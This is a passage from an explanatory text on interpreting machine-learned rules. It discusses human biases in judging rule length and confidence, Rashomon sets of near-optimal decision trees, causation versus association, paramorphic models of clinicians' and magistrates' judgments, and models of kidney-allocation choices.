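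The first experiment used 158 pairs, and participants did not see the rules' confidence or support. The table gives Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation from −1 to 1 that is zero if length and preference are unrelated. Positive values mean participants tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Pairs | Judgments | Tau | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | No |
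| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | No |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | Yes |

Participants did not significantly prefer shorter rules for any subject, and for two of the four they preferred longer ones. The strongest result, for mushrooms, comes from only ten pairs, so it may depend heavily on which rules those pairs contained.

In one pair of mushroom rules, the short rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The long rule listed gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore print colour. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare this with a distinction Michalski drew in 1983. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants, but a description that also mentions tusks, big ears and thick grey skin gives a better idea of the animal. Readers may prefer the longer rule because it looks more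 like a description.

### Misreading "and"

Another possible reason is that people misunderstand what an extra condition does. In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Of the participants, 85% said she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

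People can have a good reason to prefer longer rules. Adding "low income" to "if debts, then refuse" raises the confidence from 68% to 90%, which justifies finding the longer rule more convincing. They would be making the same mistake if they thought that the longer rule applied to more people.

Ordinary uses of "and" make this mistake easy. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, we expect people who are one or the other, not just people who are both. If we read the loan rule this way, it covers all 120 applicants who have debts, a low income or both. The officer refused 70 of them, or 58%. The rule applies only to the 50 applicants who have both debts and a low income, and he refused 90% of those.

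In their second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave new participants the same pairs of rules but added test questions about the word "and". To pass, people had to notice that one rule contained conditions that could not both be true. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared (tau fell from 0.20 to −0.03). For rules about mushrooms, tau fell only from 0.37 to 0.28 and remained significant.

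Misreading "and" may therefore explain the preference for longer rules about cities, but not most of the preference for longer rules about mushrooms. Even the result for cities is uncertain, because the new questions also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who passed the harder quiz may have been more careful readers in general.

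The rules in both experiments already used the word "simultaneously" to show that all the conditions had to hold, so this wording is evidently not enough for everyone. Earlier research suggests writing each condition as a full statement, as in "if the applicant has debts and the applicant has a low income". We could also show how the number of applicants falls from 90 to 50 when we add the second condition.

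### Conditions that look relevant

A single condition that looks relevant can make a whole rule seem more plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked other participants to rate the relevance of the features and conditions, then compared these ratings with the earlier preferences. For mushrooms, the correlation (tau) with a rule's plausibility was 0.27 for the rating of its most relevant feature and −0.11 for the average rating of its features. Only 31 people provided the mushroom ratings, and there was no such relationship for traffic accidents.

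If this result holds more widely, it is another reason people find long rules convincing, since a rule with more conditions is more likely to include one that seems relevant. It also makes redundant conditions a bigger problem, because they can make a rule more believable without changing its predictions.

People also seem to trust rules more when the conditions fit together. In an earlier study by Paulheim, people accepted a rule that predicted a high quality of living in cities that had been European capitals of culture and had many book publishers, but they found a rule less plausible if it combined the capital of culture title with the number of airlines founded in the city. Having related conditions is not evidence that a rule is more accurate.

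### Confidence without sample size

In the third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 160 judgments from 40 people on the 32 pairs of rules about films, which had the largest differences in confidence and support. For each rule, participants saw how many films met its conditions, how many of these it predicted correctly and the resulting percentage. One pair is shown below, with intervals that participants did not see.

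| Rule | Correct | Confidence | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| If an English-language film, then rated bad | 518 of 995 | 52% | 49% to 55% |
| If an English-language film released in 2010, then rated bad | 29 of 55 | 53% | 40% to 65% |

The second rule has slightly higher confidence, but the difference means almost nothing. If one fewer of its 55 films had received a bad rating, its confidence would have been 51%, lower than the first rule's.

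Across all the pairs, participants tended to prefer the rule with higher confidence (tau = 0.24). Their preferences had no significant relationship with support (tau = −0.08). In the first experiment, where a different group judged the same pairs without the numbers, tau was 0.00 for confidence and −0.07 for support. Showing the numbers therefore made people pay attention to confidence but did not make them favour rules supported by more cases.

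People notice how strong the evidence looks and give too little weight to how much of it there is, although small samples vary more by chance. Psychologists call this insensitivity to sample size. Kliegr and colleagues report in their 2018 review that even psychologists who knew statistics showed this bias, so training may not remove it.

The film experiment is fairly weak evidence of how strong the bias is. It used one subject and no experts, and it measured the effects of confidence and support separately. Longer rules often have higher confidence and lower support, so a reader who cared a little about support but more about confidence might seem to ignore support. The experiment also measured which rule seemed more plausible, not which seemed more likely to hold for new films. Someone could know that 55 films is a small sample and still find the rule believable.

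### Presenting a rule with its numbers

A rule should come with the counts behind its confidence, an interval and a base rate. For the loan officer, this could look as follows:

> The officer refused 45 of the 50 applicants who had both debts and a low income (90%). For similar applicants, his refusal rate is probably between 79% and 96%. He refused 80 of the 200 applicants overall (40%).

For the Friday rule, we would report 5 refusals out of 5, with an interval of 57% to 100%. We would also report the 45 refusals out of 50 for such applicants on all days, instead of the overall base rate.

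Kliegr and colleagues recommend writing "80 out of 100" instead of "80%", because people in many psychological experiments made fewer mistakes with frequencies. They add that such advice still needs testing on machine-learned rules. The film experiment tested part of it by showing both counts and percentages, and participants still took no account of support. Showing counts may therefore not be enough to make readers consider support. Participants could easily see that 53% is more than 52%, but they had to work out for themselves what the difference between 995 films and 55 meant for the two percentages.

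An interval does this for the reader, and a base rate shows whether the rule adds any information. If about half of all films had bad ratings, for example, neither film rule would be of much use. The film experiment showed neither intervals nor base rates, so we cannot tell from it how much they would help.

Because readers compare rules mainly by confidence, it may be better to give them a figure that already allows for sample size. If we ranked the film rules by the lower ends of their intervals, the broad rule would come first, with 49% against 40%. The loan refusal rule would come ahead of the Friday rule, with 79% against 57%. But a reader could mistake 79% for the share of applicants the officer actually refused, so the display should label it as a cautious estimate and show the 45 out of 50 beside it.

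## Different rules from the same data, and rules that do not name causes

Even when a rule comes with its counts, an interval and a base rate, a different set of rules may fit the same decisions equally well. One example comes from the loan tree that tests income before debts:

```
Low income?
  yes -> Debts?
           yes -> refuse    (45 of 50)
           no  -> approve   (21 of 30)
  no  -> approve            (94 of 120)
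```

It makes the same predictions as the tree that tests debts first, but the two trees have only the refusal rule in common.

| Applicant | Prediction | Conditions if debts come first | Conditions if income comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, low income | Refuse | Debts and low income (90%) | Debts and low income (90%) |
| Debts, income not low | Approve | Debts and income not low (60%) | Income not low (78%) |
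| No debts, low income | Approve | No debts (83%) | No debts and low income (70%) |
| No debts, income not low | Approve | No debts (83%) | Income not low (78%) |

The trees also differ in which feature appears to matter more. Software often ranks features by how much their tests lower the Gini impurity. By that measure, debts account for 69% of the reduction in the first tree and 40% in the second. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* gives a similar example, in which one feature looks twice as important as the other in one tree and half as important in an equivalent tree. The order of the tests is therefore no evidence that the officer looks at debts before income.

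### Four changed decisions

A small change in the data can determine which of these trees we get. Suppose the officer had refused 14 instead of 16 of the 40 applicants with debts and an income that is not low, and 11 instead of 9 of the 30 with a low income and no debts. The other 196 decisions and the total of 80 refusals stay the same.

| First test | Gini impurity, original decisions | Gini impurity, four decisions changed |
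|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.354 | 0.373 |
| Income | 0.379 | 0.360 |

Income now comes first, so the program grows the second tree. It still gives each applicant the same prediction as the first tree, and it still makes 40 errors. If only one decision had changed in each group, debts would have stayed narrowly ahead.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) grew one tree on half of their training data about patients with sarcoma, a type of tumour, and another on all of it. The first tree had a depth of four and used five features, while the second had a depth of two and used two features. A doctor who had learned to rely on the first tree might well not trust the second.

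Decision trees are unstable when many models with different structures are almost equally accurate, because a slight change in the data can change which one is most accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder.

### The set of almost equally good trees

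Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, give the idea an exact form. They score each tree by its error rate plus the penalty λ for each leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree T for which

score(T) ≤ (1 + ε) × score of the best tree,

where ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. With λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the best loan trees score 0.26, so the limit is 0.286. Five trees are within it.

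| Tree | Leaves | Errors in 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, then income for applicants with debts | 3 | 40 | 0.26 |
| Income, then debts for applicants with low incomes | 3 | 40 | 0.26 |
| Debts only | 2 | 48 | 0.28 |
| Debts, then income on both sides | 4 | 40 | 0.28 |
| Income, then debts on both sides | 4 | 40 | 0.28 |

Four of these trees make identical predictions. The tree that tests only debts differs because it also predicts refusal for the 40 applicants who have debts but not a low income.

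Real data allow too many possible trees to check one by one. With ten yes-or-no features and a depth of up to four, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰. TreeFARMS, the program by Xin and colleagues, first finds the best tree and uses it to calculate the limit. It then builds trees piece by piece and calculates the lowest score each unfinished tree could reach. If that score is above the limit, the program discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it. An ordinary exact search would lose the near-best trees because it discards anything that cannot beat the best one.

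Suppose the program tests income first and refuses everyone with a low income. This rule makes 26 errors, which add 0.13 to the score, and the two leaves add 0.04. The total is 0.17, well within the limit, before counting any errors on the other 120 applicants. Some of those applicants have identical features but different labels, so any tree must get at least 26 of them wrong. That adds another 0.13 and raises the lowest possible score to 0.30, so the program can stop there.

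On the COMPAS criminal records, with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, Xin and colleagues found a set of about 10¹² trees. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, consider more than a million trees impractical to analyse. Their program produces the trees in order of score, so the user can stop after the best hundred or thousand.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* describes a program that gains speed by giving up the guarantee of finding every near-optimal tree. On data about customers leaving a company, it took 35 seconds, while the exact program of Arslan and colleagues took nearly 35 hours. Where a complete set was available for comparison, it recovered more than 98% of the trees on average. On each of two large datasets, it found over a million near-optimal trees.

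### How far the trees agree

Many of the trees in these sets are duplicates, meaning they make the same predictions. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* counted them for four datasets, with trees of depth up to three. The middle column leaves out trees in which a final test leads to the same class on both sides.

| Dataset | Trees in the set | Without pointless final tests | Different sets of predictions |
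|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupons | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Only 8% to 20% of the trees made distinct predictions. Counting how many trees contain a rule can therefore be misleading, because some sets of predictions can be written as many more trees than others.

The counts come from a method that reduces each tree to its shortest logical formula. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that this can take exponential time. They also warn that the method could miss some duplicates unless the software runs the same way every time, which is hard to guarantee.

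A program can check in polynomial time whether two decision trees classify every possible case the same way. One simple way is to compare every path in one tree with every path in the other. The trees differ only if some possible case follows a path in each tree and the two paths end in different classes. The two three-leaf loan trees have nine pairs of paths, and no applicant can follow a refusal path in one tree and an approval path in the other.

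The remaining trees can disagree about many people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) examines a set of over two million trees for employment data. The set's ambiguity, the share of people for whom at least one tree gives a conflicting prediction, was about 52%. In the loan example it is 20%, because the five trees disagree about 40 of the 200 applicants. Adding trees to a set can never lower its ambiguity, so a high figure may come from a few unusual trees.

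Agreement about features is often better. Arslan and colleagues measured a feature's importance by how much worse the trees' scores became without it. They listed the five most important features according to the single best tree and according to the best 10,000 trees, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either. The result was at least 0.8 on 19 of 29 datasets, which is a demanding standard because two lists sharing four features score only 0.67. The full rankings agreed much less, with a correlation of at least 0.7 on only five datasets. Replacing the single best tree with the best 100 raised this to 17 datasets.

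Trees that use the same features can still have different rules, as the two loan trees do. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on such disagreements, reports that almost equally good models often differ in how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Advice based on one model also often fails for another. For example, a refused applicant with debts and a low income could be approved under the three-leaf loan trees if she raised her income, but this would make no difference under the tree that tests only debts.

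### Checking rules by resampling

The bootstrap is a common way to check whether a rule is stable. The program draws 200 cases at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It grows a new tree on this sample and repeats the process, perhaps a thousand times. The user can then count how often each rule appears among the trees.

For the loan table, the tree would split on income first in roughly a quarter of the samples. In about one sample in ten, refusals would outnumber approvals among applicants who have debts but not a low income, so the tree would refuse everyone with debts. If the program removes splits that do not change a prediction, the rule "if debts and low income, then refuse" would appear in about nine samples in ten, and "if no debts, then approve" would appear in about three quarters of them.

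Counting exact matches is too strict when features are numbers, because two trees may split income at slightly different amounts. Bertsimas and Digalakis instead measure the distance between trees by pairing up their paths. Two paths are close if they cover similar ranges of each feature and end in the same class. The distance between the two three-leaf loan trees is about 3% of the maximum for their depth. The distance between the four-leaf trees is zero, because they have the same paths and differ only in the order of the tests.

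They use this distance to choose a stable tree. They grow many trees on bootstrap samples of half the data, then many more on samples of all the data, and look for a tree in the second group that is accurate and close to those in the first. Across six medical datasets, choosing the most stable of these trees instead of the most accurate reduced the average distance by 38%. It also lowered the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk, from 0.80 to 0.76.

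The bootstrap finds only a small part of the Rashomon set. On one artificial dataset, Xin and colleagues found about 10⁸ near-optimal trees, while growing trees on many subsets of the data produced around 20,000 different trees, most of them outside the set. A rule that appears in every bootstrap tree may be missing from many equally good trees, because the same algorithm, with the same biases, grew every bootstrap tree.

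### What exact search can fix

An exact search removes the instability that comes from choosing one test at a time, so a slightly better score for debts at the first split no longer determines the rest of the tree. Bertsimas and Digalakis say that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable, since the best tree can change when the data change.

Exact search also cannot settle a tie. With either version of the loan data, the two three-leaf trees make the same 40 errors, so the software's choice between them is arbitrary.

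What it can do is limit how far the best tree can move. Xin and colleagues prove that if we delete k of N cases, the tree that is then best was already in the original Rashomon set, provided that

ε ≥ 2k / (N × score of the best tree).

For four deleted loan applications, this gives ε = 8/(200 × 0.26), or about 0.15. Whichever four we delete, the new best tree scores at most 0.30 on the full table. The same limit holds if we change four labels instead. A list of every tree scoring up to 0.30 therefore includes every tree that either change could make the best.

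Vidal and Ferry conclude from the Rashomon effect that accuracy alone cannot justify the choice of a model. The user can choose a simpler or fairer one instead. Xin and colleagues add that the user could pick a tree that agrees with a hypothesis about causes, but the hypothesis cannot come from the trees' scores.

### Confidence and the effect of a change

A rule's confidence describes the cases that already meet its conditions. For the refusal rule, it is

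P(refused | debts, low income) = 0.90.

An applicant who wants to know whether to pay off her debts is asking about a different quantity. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it is

P(refused | do(no debts), low income),

the share of low-income applicants the officer would refuse if someone cleared all their debts and changed nothing else directly. The officer refused 30% of the low-income applicants who had no debts, but that need not be the answer. Those applicants may also have had steadier jobs or better repayment records, and paying off a debt would not give anyone else the same history.

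The difference is easiest to see when two features nearly always go together. Suppose the loan table also flags certain postcodes, and the flag matches whether the applicant has debts for 198 of the 200 applicants. One exception has debts, does not have a low income, lives outside the flagged area, and was approved. The other has no debts, has a low income, lives inside the flagged area, and was refused.

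A split on the postcode flag gives a Gini impurity of 0.343, compared with 0.354 for debts, so the flag replaces debts at the top of the tree.

| Rule | Conclusion holds for | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| If flagged postcode and low income, then refuse | 46 of 51 | 90% |
| If flagged postcode and income not low, then approve | 23 of 39 | 59% |
| If not flagged, then approve | 92 of 110 | 84% |

This tree makes 39 errors instead of 40, and its prediction differs from the original tree's for only one applicant. Yet the officer may never have looked at the postcode. If he decided only by debts and income, with the refusal rates in the original table, the two exceptions would still come out this way about 18% of the time. Going by the postcode tree, a refused applicant should move house. If the officer considers debts instead, moving will not help her, but paying them off might.

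We can at least look for signs of this in the Rashomon set. Xin and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest importance each feature has across the near-optimal trees. In data on bar coupons, how often people already went to bars was important in every good tree. In the loan table with the postcode flag, debts and postcode would each have a minimum importance of zero, because a good tree can use either one without the other. We would then know that the two are interchangeable for prediction, but not which one the officer uses.

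Features that stand in for each other also make it hard to keep a forbidden feature out of a decision. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that a London medical school used in the 1970s and 1980s to screen applicants. It had no record of ethnicity, but it still discriminated against ethnic minorities by using surnames and places of birth. A rule extracted from its decisions might not have mentioned ethnicity.

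### Asthma and pneumonia

Acting on an association can be dangerous. Lage and colleagues recall a pneumonia example that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk.

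Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Invented figures show how this extra treatment can make asthma look protective.

| Patients | Intensive care: deaths | Ordinary care: deaths | All: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |
| No asthma | 4 of 100 (4%) | 108 of 900 (12%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

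Patients with asthma do worse than other patients in either kind of care, but their overall death rate is lower because most of them get intensive care. The rule "if asthma, then survives" has a confidence of 93.5% and covers 1,000 patients. It would also pass a test on held-out records, because hospitals treated the patients in those records the same way.

If a hospital used the rule to give all patients with asthma ordinary care, and the 20% death rate applied to them, about 200 in 1,000 would die instead of 65, and the rule would no longer be correct. The researchers did not use their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern along with others that nobody had noticed. They chose a less accurate model that they could inspect.

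### Finding out what a change would do

The most direct way to learn whether a feature affects someone's decisions is to vary it at random. In a choice experiment, the loan officer would decide on invented applications in which a computer had set the debts, income and postcode independently at random. Applicants with flagged postcodes would then be no more likely than others to have debts. If the officer refused them more often than other applicants, by more than chance could explain, the postcode itself must have affected his decisions.

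Such experiments need many decisions to detect small effects. Suppose the officer refuses 42 of 100 applicants with flagged postcodes and 38 of 100 others. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 2,300 decisions in total. The officer may also be less careful when no money is at stake, and some random combinations, such as a very high income with no job, may be odd enough to change how he decides. The measured effect is an average over the other features, so a different mix of incomes could change it. Even a clear effect would not show the steps by which he decides.

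The experiment is much easier with a trained model, because we can run the same case twice with one feature changed. If we treat the original loan tree as the model, switching debts on or off changes the decision for all 80 applicants with low incomes and for none of the other 120. Switching the postcode flag never changes the decision. Unlike an officer, a deterministic model always returns the same output for the same case, so we do not need to average over repeated decisions.

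Changing one feature at a time can still mislead. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has debts or a flagged postcode, and we test it on an applicant who has both. The model still refuses if we remove either one, so neither seems to matter, but it would approve the applicant if we removed both. Changing a feature can also produce a case unlike any in the training data. The postcode table contains only two applicants whose debts and postcode flag do not match, so a model trained on it has little data behind its decisions on others like them.

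These tests also concern only the model's output. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. Adding snow to a photo of a husky could change the classifier's answer without changing the animal. Similarly, changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record shows how the model uses that entry, but not what would happen to the patient under different care.

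When we have only past records, we need assumptions to estimate an effect. In the original loan table, the officer refused 68% of applicants with debts and 17% of those without, a difference of about 51 percentage points. Some of this difference may come from income, because applicants with debts more often had low incomes. We can compare applicants with similar incomes instead.

| Income | Refused, with debts | Refused, without debts | Difference |
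|---|---|---|---|
| Low (80 applicants) | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Not low (120 applicants) | 40% | 12.5% | 27.5 points |

Weighting the two differences by the number of applicants gives an average of 40.5 points. This is the average effect of debts only if, among people in the same income group, nothing else that affects the officer's decision is related to having debts. If he also refuses people for missed payments, which the table does not record, some of those refusals will look like an effect of debts. Testing on held-out data from the same records would not reveal the mistake.

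The method also needs similar people with and without the feature. Only one of the 90 applicants in the flagged area has no debts, and only one of the other 110 has debts. If we compared applicants within the same postcode group as well, the estimate would depend almost entirely on those two people.

Adding features to a comparison can also change the question it answers. In the pneumonia example, asthma looks harmful when patients are compared within the same kind of care, but protective when all patients are compared. The first comparison is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to move asthmatic patients out of intensive care, provided that the patients in each kind of care were otherwise equally ill. The second describes how asthmatic patients fare under existing practice. Choosing between them requires knowing that the asthma diagnosis affected the care, and a table of features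 and labels does not record which came first.

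## Rules fitted to people's choices

An experiment with randomised applications can show that debts affect an officer's decisions, but not what he does between opening a file and deciding on it. Rules fitted to his past decisions predict what he chooses, but this doesn't show that he follows them.

Saying that the officer "follows" a rule can mean either that his decisions agree with it or that he uses it to reach them. High confidence on held-out cases is good evidence of agreement, but it does not establish that he uses the rule, because different processes can lead to the same decisions.

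### Three officers and one tree

Suppose three officers, Ada, Ben and Carol, each decide the same 200 loan applications. Each refuses exactly the 50 applicants who have debts and a low income, with no exceptions, but they work differently:

- Ada checks for debts and approves at once if there are none. If there are debts, she checks the income and refuses if it is low.
- Ben gives one point for debts and one for a low income, and refuses anyone with two points.
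- Carol reads neither entry. A clerk puts a red flag on the file of every applicant with debts and a low income, and Carol refuses the flagged applicants.

The table of cases does not record the flag. The program therefore receives three identical tables and grows the same tree from each.

```
Low income?
  yes -> Debts?
           yes -> refuse    (50 of 50)
           no  -> approve   (30 of 30)
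  no  -> approve            (120 of 120)
```

Every rule from this tree has a confidence of 100%, and that will hold for new applications as long as the officers and the clerk don't change their habits. The program tests income first because splitting on income gives a lower average Gini impurity (0.188) than splitting on debts (0.222). Ada, the only officer who works through the tests one at a time, does them in the opposite order.

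More applications of the same kind would not help, because the three tables would stay identical. Recording the flag would not help either, because the program would then split only on the flag for all three officers, although Ada and Ben ignore it.

The differences start to matter when something changes.

| Change | Ada | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk forgets to flag an applicant with debts and a low income | Refuses | Refuses | Approves |
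| An applicant pays off her debts after the clerk has flagged her file | Approves | Approves | Refuses |
| The bank adds missed payments to the file, Ben gives a point for them, and an applicant has debts and missed payments but a good income | Approves | Refuses | Approves |

An applicant whom Carol refused could use the tree to decide what to change, pay off her debts and still be refused. She could not have foreseen this from the tree's perfect record on past applications.

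### Paramorphic models

Psychologists met this problem long before anyone extracted rules from decision trees. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, discussed formulas that predict a clinician's judgments from the information in a patient's file. He pointed out that even a formula that predicted every judgment would not reveal the mental process behind them, because a different formula might predict them equally well. His example uses two pieces of information, X and Y:

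J = X + Y

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

As long as X + Y is not negative, the two formulas give the same judgment J. A good fit is therefore no more evidence that the clinician adds two numbers than that he squares them, multiplies them and takes a root.

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a chemist cannot tell them apart by composition alone, but optical tests show that their crystals have different structures. He compared a formula fitted to someone's judgments to the chemical formula. Both are accurate and useful for prediction, but they leave out properties that other tests could reveal.

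Hoffman did not consider this a serious weakness. For his purposes, "mental process" meant only the relationship between the information and the judgment, and he considered a model that predicted well an adequate description of it. In that sense, Ada, Ben and Carol have the same mental process. Readers go wrong when they take a model that is adequate in Hoffman's sense as an account of what the person does.

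Hoffman's own data show how easily this could happen. A psychologist who judged people's sociability from eight personality scores said he looked for patterns, ignored most scores near the average, and considered some scores only in pairs. Hoffman built a model with these features and compared it with a weighted sum of the eight scores. The weighted sum correlated 0.91 with the psychologist's judgments, and the model based on his own account correlated 0.88.

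A weighted sum can closely imitate other processes, so predicting the psychologist's judgements with one doesn't show that he added up the scores. One point for debts, one for a low income and a threshold of two reproduces Ada's decisions exactly, although she never adds anything up. The psychologist may have looked for patterns in a way that a weighted sum happened to predict well, or that Hoffman's more complicated formula failed to capture. Hoffman leaned towards concluding that the psychologist was wrong about himself, suggesting that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he called such conclusions reckless on the evidence of one person.

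### Models that outperform the people they copy

A model of a person's judgments can be better at the task than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 patients to distinguish psychotic from neurotic ones, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

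Goldberg then compared the ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for their models. The model was more accurate than the clinician it was based on in 25 of the 29 cases. When he built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

A model that diagnoses better than a clinician must differ from him about some patients, so it cannot be a complete copy of what he does. Goldberg argues that the model does better because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same scores differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. The model keeps the clinician's usual weighting of the scores and removes the random variation.

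Goldberg's equations show what else the model removes. The correlation between a clinician's ratings and the diagnoses is

G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²),

while the correlation for the model is just G × Rₑ. Here Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ how well the best weighted sum predicts the clinician's ratings. G is the correlation between these two sums. C is the correlation between what the sums leave unexplained in the diagnoses and in the ratings, so a positive C means that the clinician knows something useful that a weighted sum misses.

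With the average values of G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08, the model's correlation is 0.31. The two parts of the clinician's correlation are 0.24 and 0.05. The typical clinician therefore lost about 0.07 because a weighted sum did not fully predict his ratings, and gained back about 0.05 through skill that the model did not capture. The model was still more accurate overall.

Goldberg describes an earlier experiment by Yntema and Torgerson that shows this more clearly. They trained people to judge objects by size, shape and colour, using a scoring system in which the three features interacted. By the end, one person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct ones. A weighted sum fitted to that person's answers reached 0.89, although the correct answers did not come from a weighted sum. Goldberg wrote that researchers had used such models, "probably somewhat inappropriately",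 to explain how clinicians combine information.

The same could happen with the original loan officer. The tree fitted to his 200 decisions misclassifies 40 of them. If those 40 were lapses, a bank that applied the tree consistently might predict defaults better than he does. If he made them because he knew about guarantors, the tree would probably do worse. Either way, we couldn't learn how he reads a file from how well the tree predicts defaults.

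### Bail and traffic courts

One way to learn more about how people make decisions is to compare how well models based on different processes predict their choices. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared two models of bail decisions in two London courts. One model combined all the relevant information, as the principles of due process require. The other, the matching heuristic, used only a few pieces of information and predicted the decisions better in both courts.

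The matching heuristic checks up to k warning signs in order. It predicts a punitive decision, such as refusing bail, as soon as it finds one, and a lenient decision if it finds none. It orders the signs by their "utilisation validity", the share of past cases with that sign in which the court was punitive. This share is the confidence of the rule "if this sign is present, then punitive".

The most useful signs in Dhami's study were earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and a previous court. She concluded that the judges were "passing the buck". If so, they resemble Carol, who relies on the clerk. Judges and prosecutors may instead have reacted independently to the same facts in a case. Dhami's finding that the earlier decisions had no significant relationship with the characteristics of the case makes this less likely, but both groups may have reacted to something the records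 left out.

In her doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) also studied individual magistrates' decisions on hypothetical cases. The matching heuristic again predicted their decisions better than either of two models that weighed and combined the information. She describes magistrates as searching through little of the available information and basing each decision on a single piece of it.

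The matching heuristic predicts a punitive decision whenever at least one of its k signs is present, whatever their order. Its predictions therefore cannot show on their own that magistrates check the signs one at a time and stop at the first one they find. For example, one magistrate might refuse bail as soon as she sees that the police opposed it, and check the prosecution's view only if they did not. A colleague might always read both opinions before deciding, and refuse bail if either opposed it. The two would make identical decisions.

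For every version of the matching heuristic, there is a weighted sum that makes the same predictions. It gives each of the k signs a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero, and predicts a punitive decision if the total is at least one. A weighted sum with freely chosen weights can therefore always fit the original cases at least as well as the heuristic. Dhami's weighted model did worse because it set its weights by a fixed formula based on how often courts were punitive when each sign was present. Her comparison is good evidence that a few signs are enough to predict most bail decisions well, but much weaker evidence that magistrates look at only a few.

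The heuristic's advantage also depends on the details of both models. Researchers later compared the two models using 639 closed cases from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town. They combined each offender's fine, licence suspension and prison term into one measure of severity and split it at the median, so guessing would be right about half the time. They fitted the models to a random half of the cases, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 50 times.

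The warning sign for each feature can be chosen by support or by confidence. Suppose 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women received severe punishments. Dhami's method would use "male" as the sign because more men than women were punished severely, so "male" has higher support (60% against 18%). Choosing by confidence would give "female", because a larger share of the women were punished severely (90% against 75%). Choosing signs by confidence raised the heuristic's accuracy on new cases from 57% to 61%.

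The heuristic and the weighted sum predicted the traffic judges' decisions about equally well when signs were chosen by confidence, but the weighted sum was significantly better with Dhami's method. The heuristic used fewer than two features on average, while the weighted sum used at least six. This is a good reason to prefer the heuristic as a short summary, but it does not show that the judges considered only two features. The heuristic was also correct only around 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so it leaves most of the difference between severe and lenient punishments unexplained.

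### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tried to design models that more closely match how people decide. They used data from two studies in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The first study had 15 participants, who saw each patient's number of dependents, expected extra decades of life, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. The second had 40 participants and used some different features. Participants averaged more than 300 usable choices, enough to fit a separate model to each person.

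Cousins and colleagues' own models have two stages. The first converts each feature into a score, which need not rise evenly. For example, the step from no dependents to one can count for much more than the step from one to two. The second stage adds up the scores for each patient and compares the totals:

P(choose A over B) = σ(Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(Bᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the learned conversion for feature i, and σ turns the difference into a probability. In a more flexible version, the value of one feature can change how the model converts the others. An ordinary logistic model is the special case in which every conversion is a straight line.

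The table gives average accuracy on choices not used to fit the models. The last column is for five simulated people, whose decision procedures the researchers wrote.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Logistic model | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
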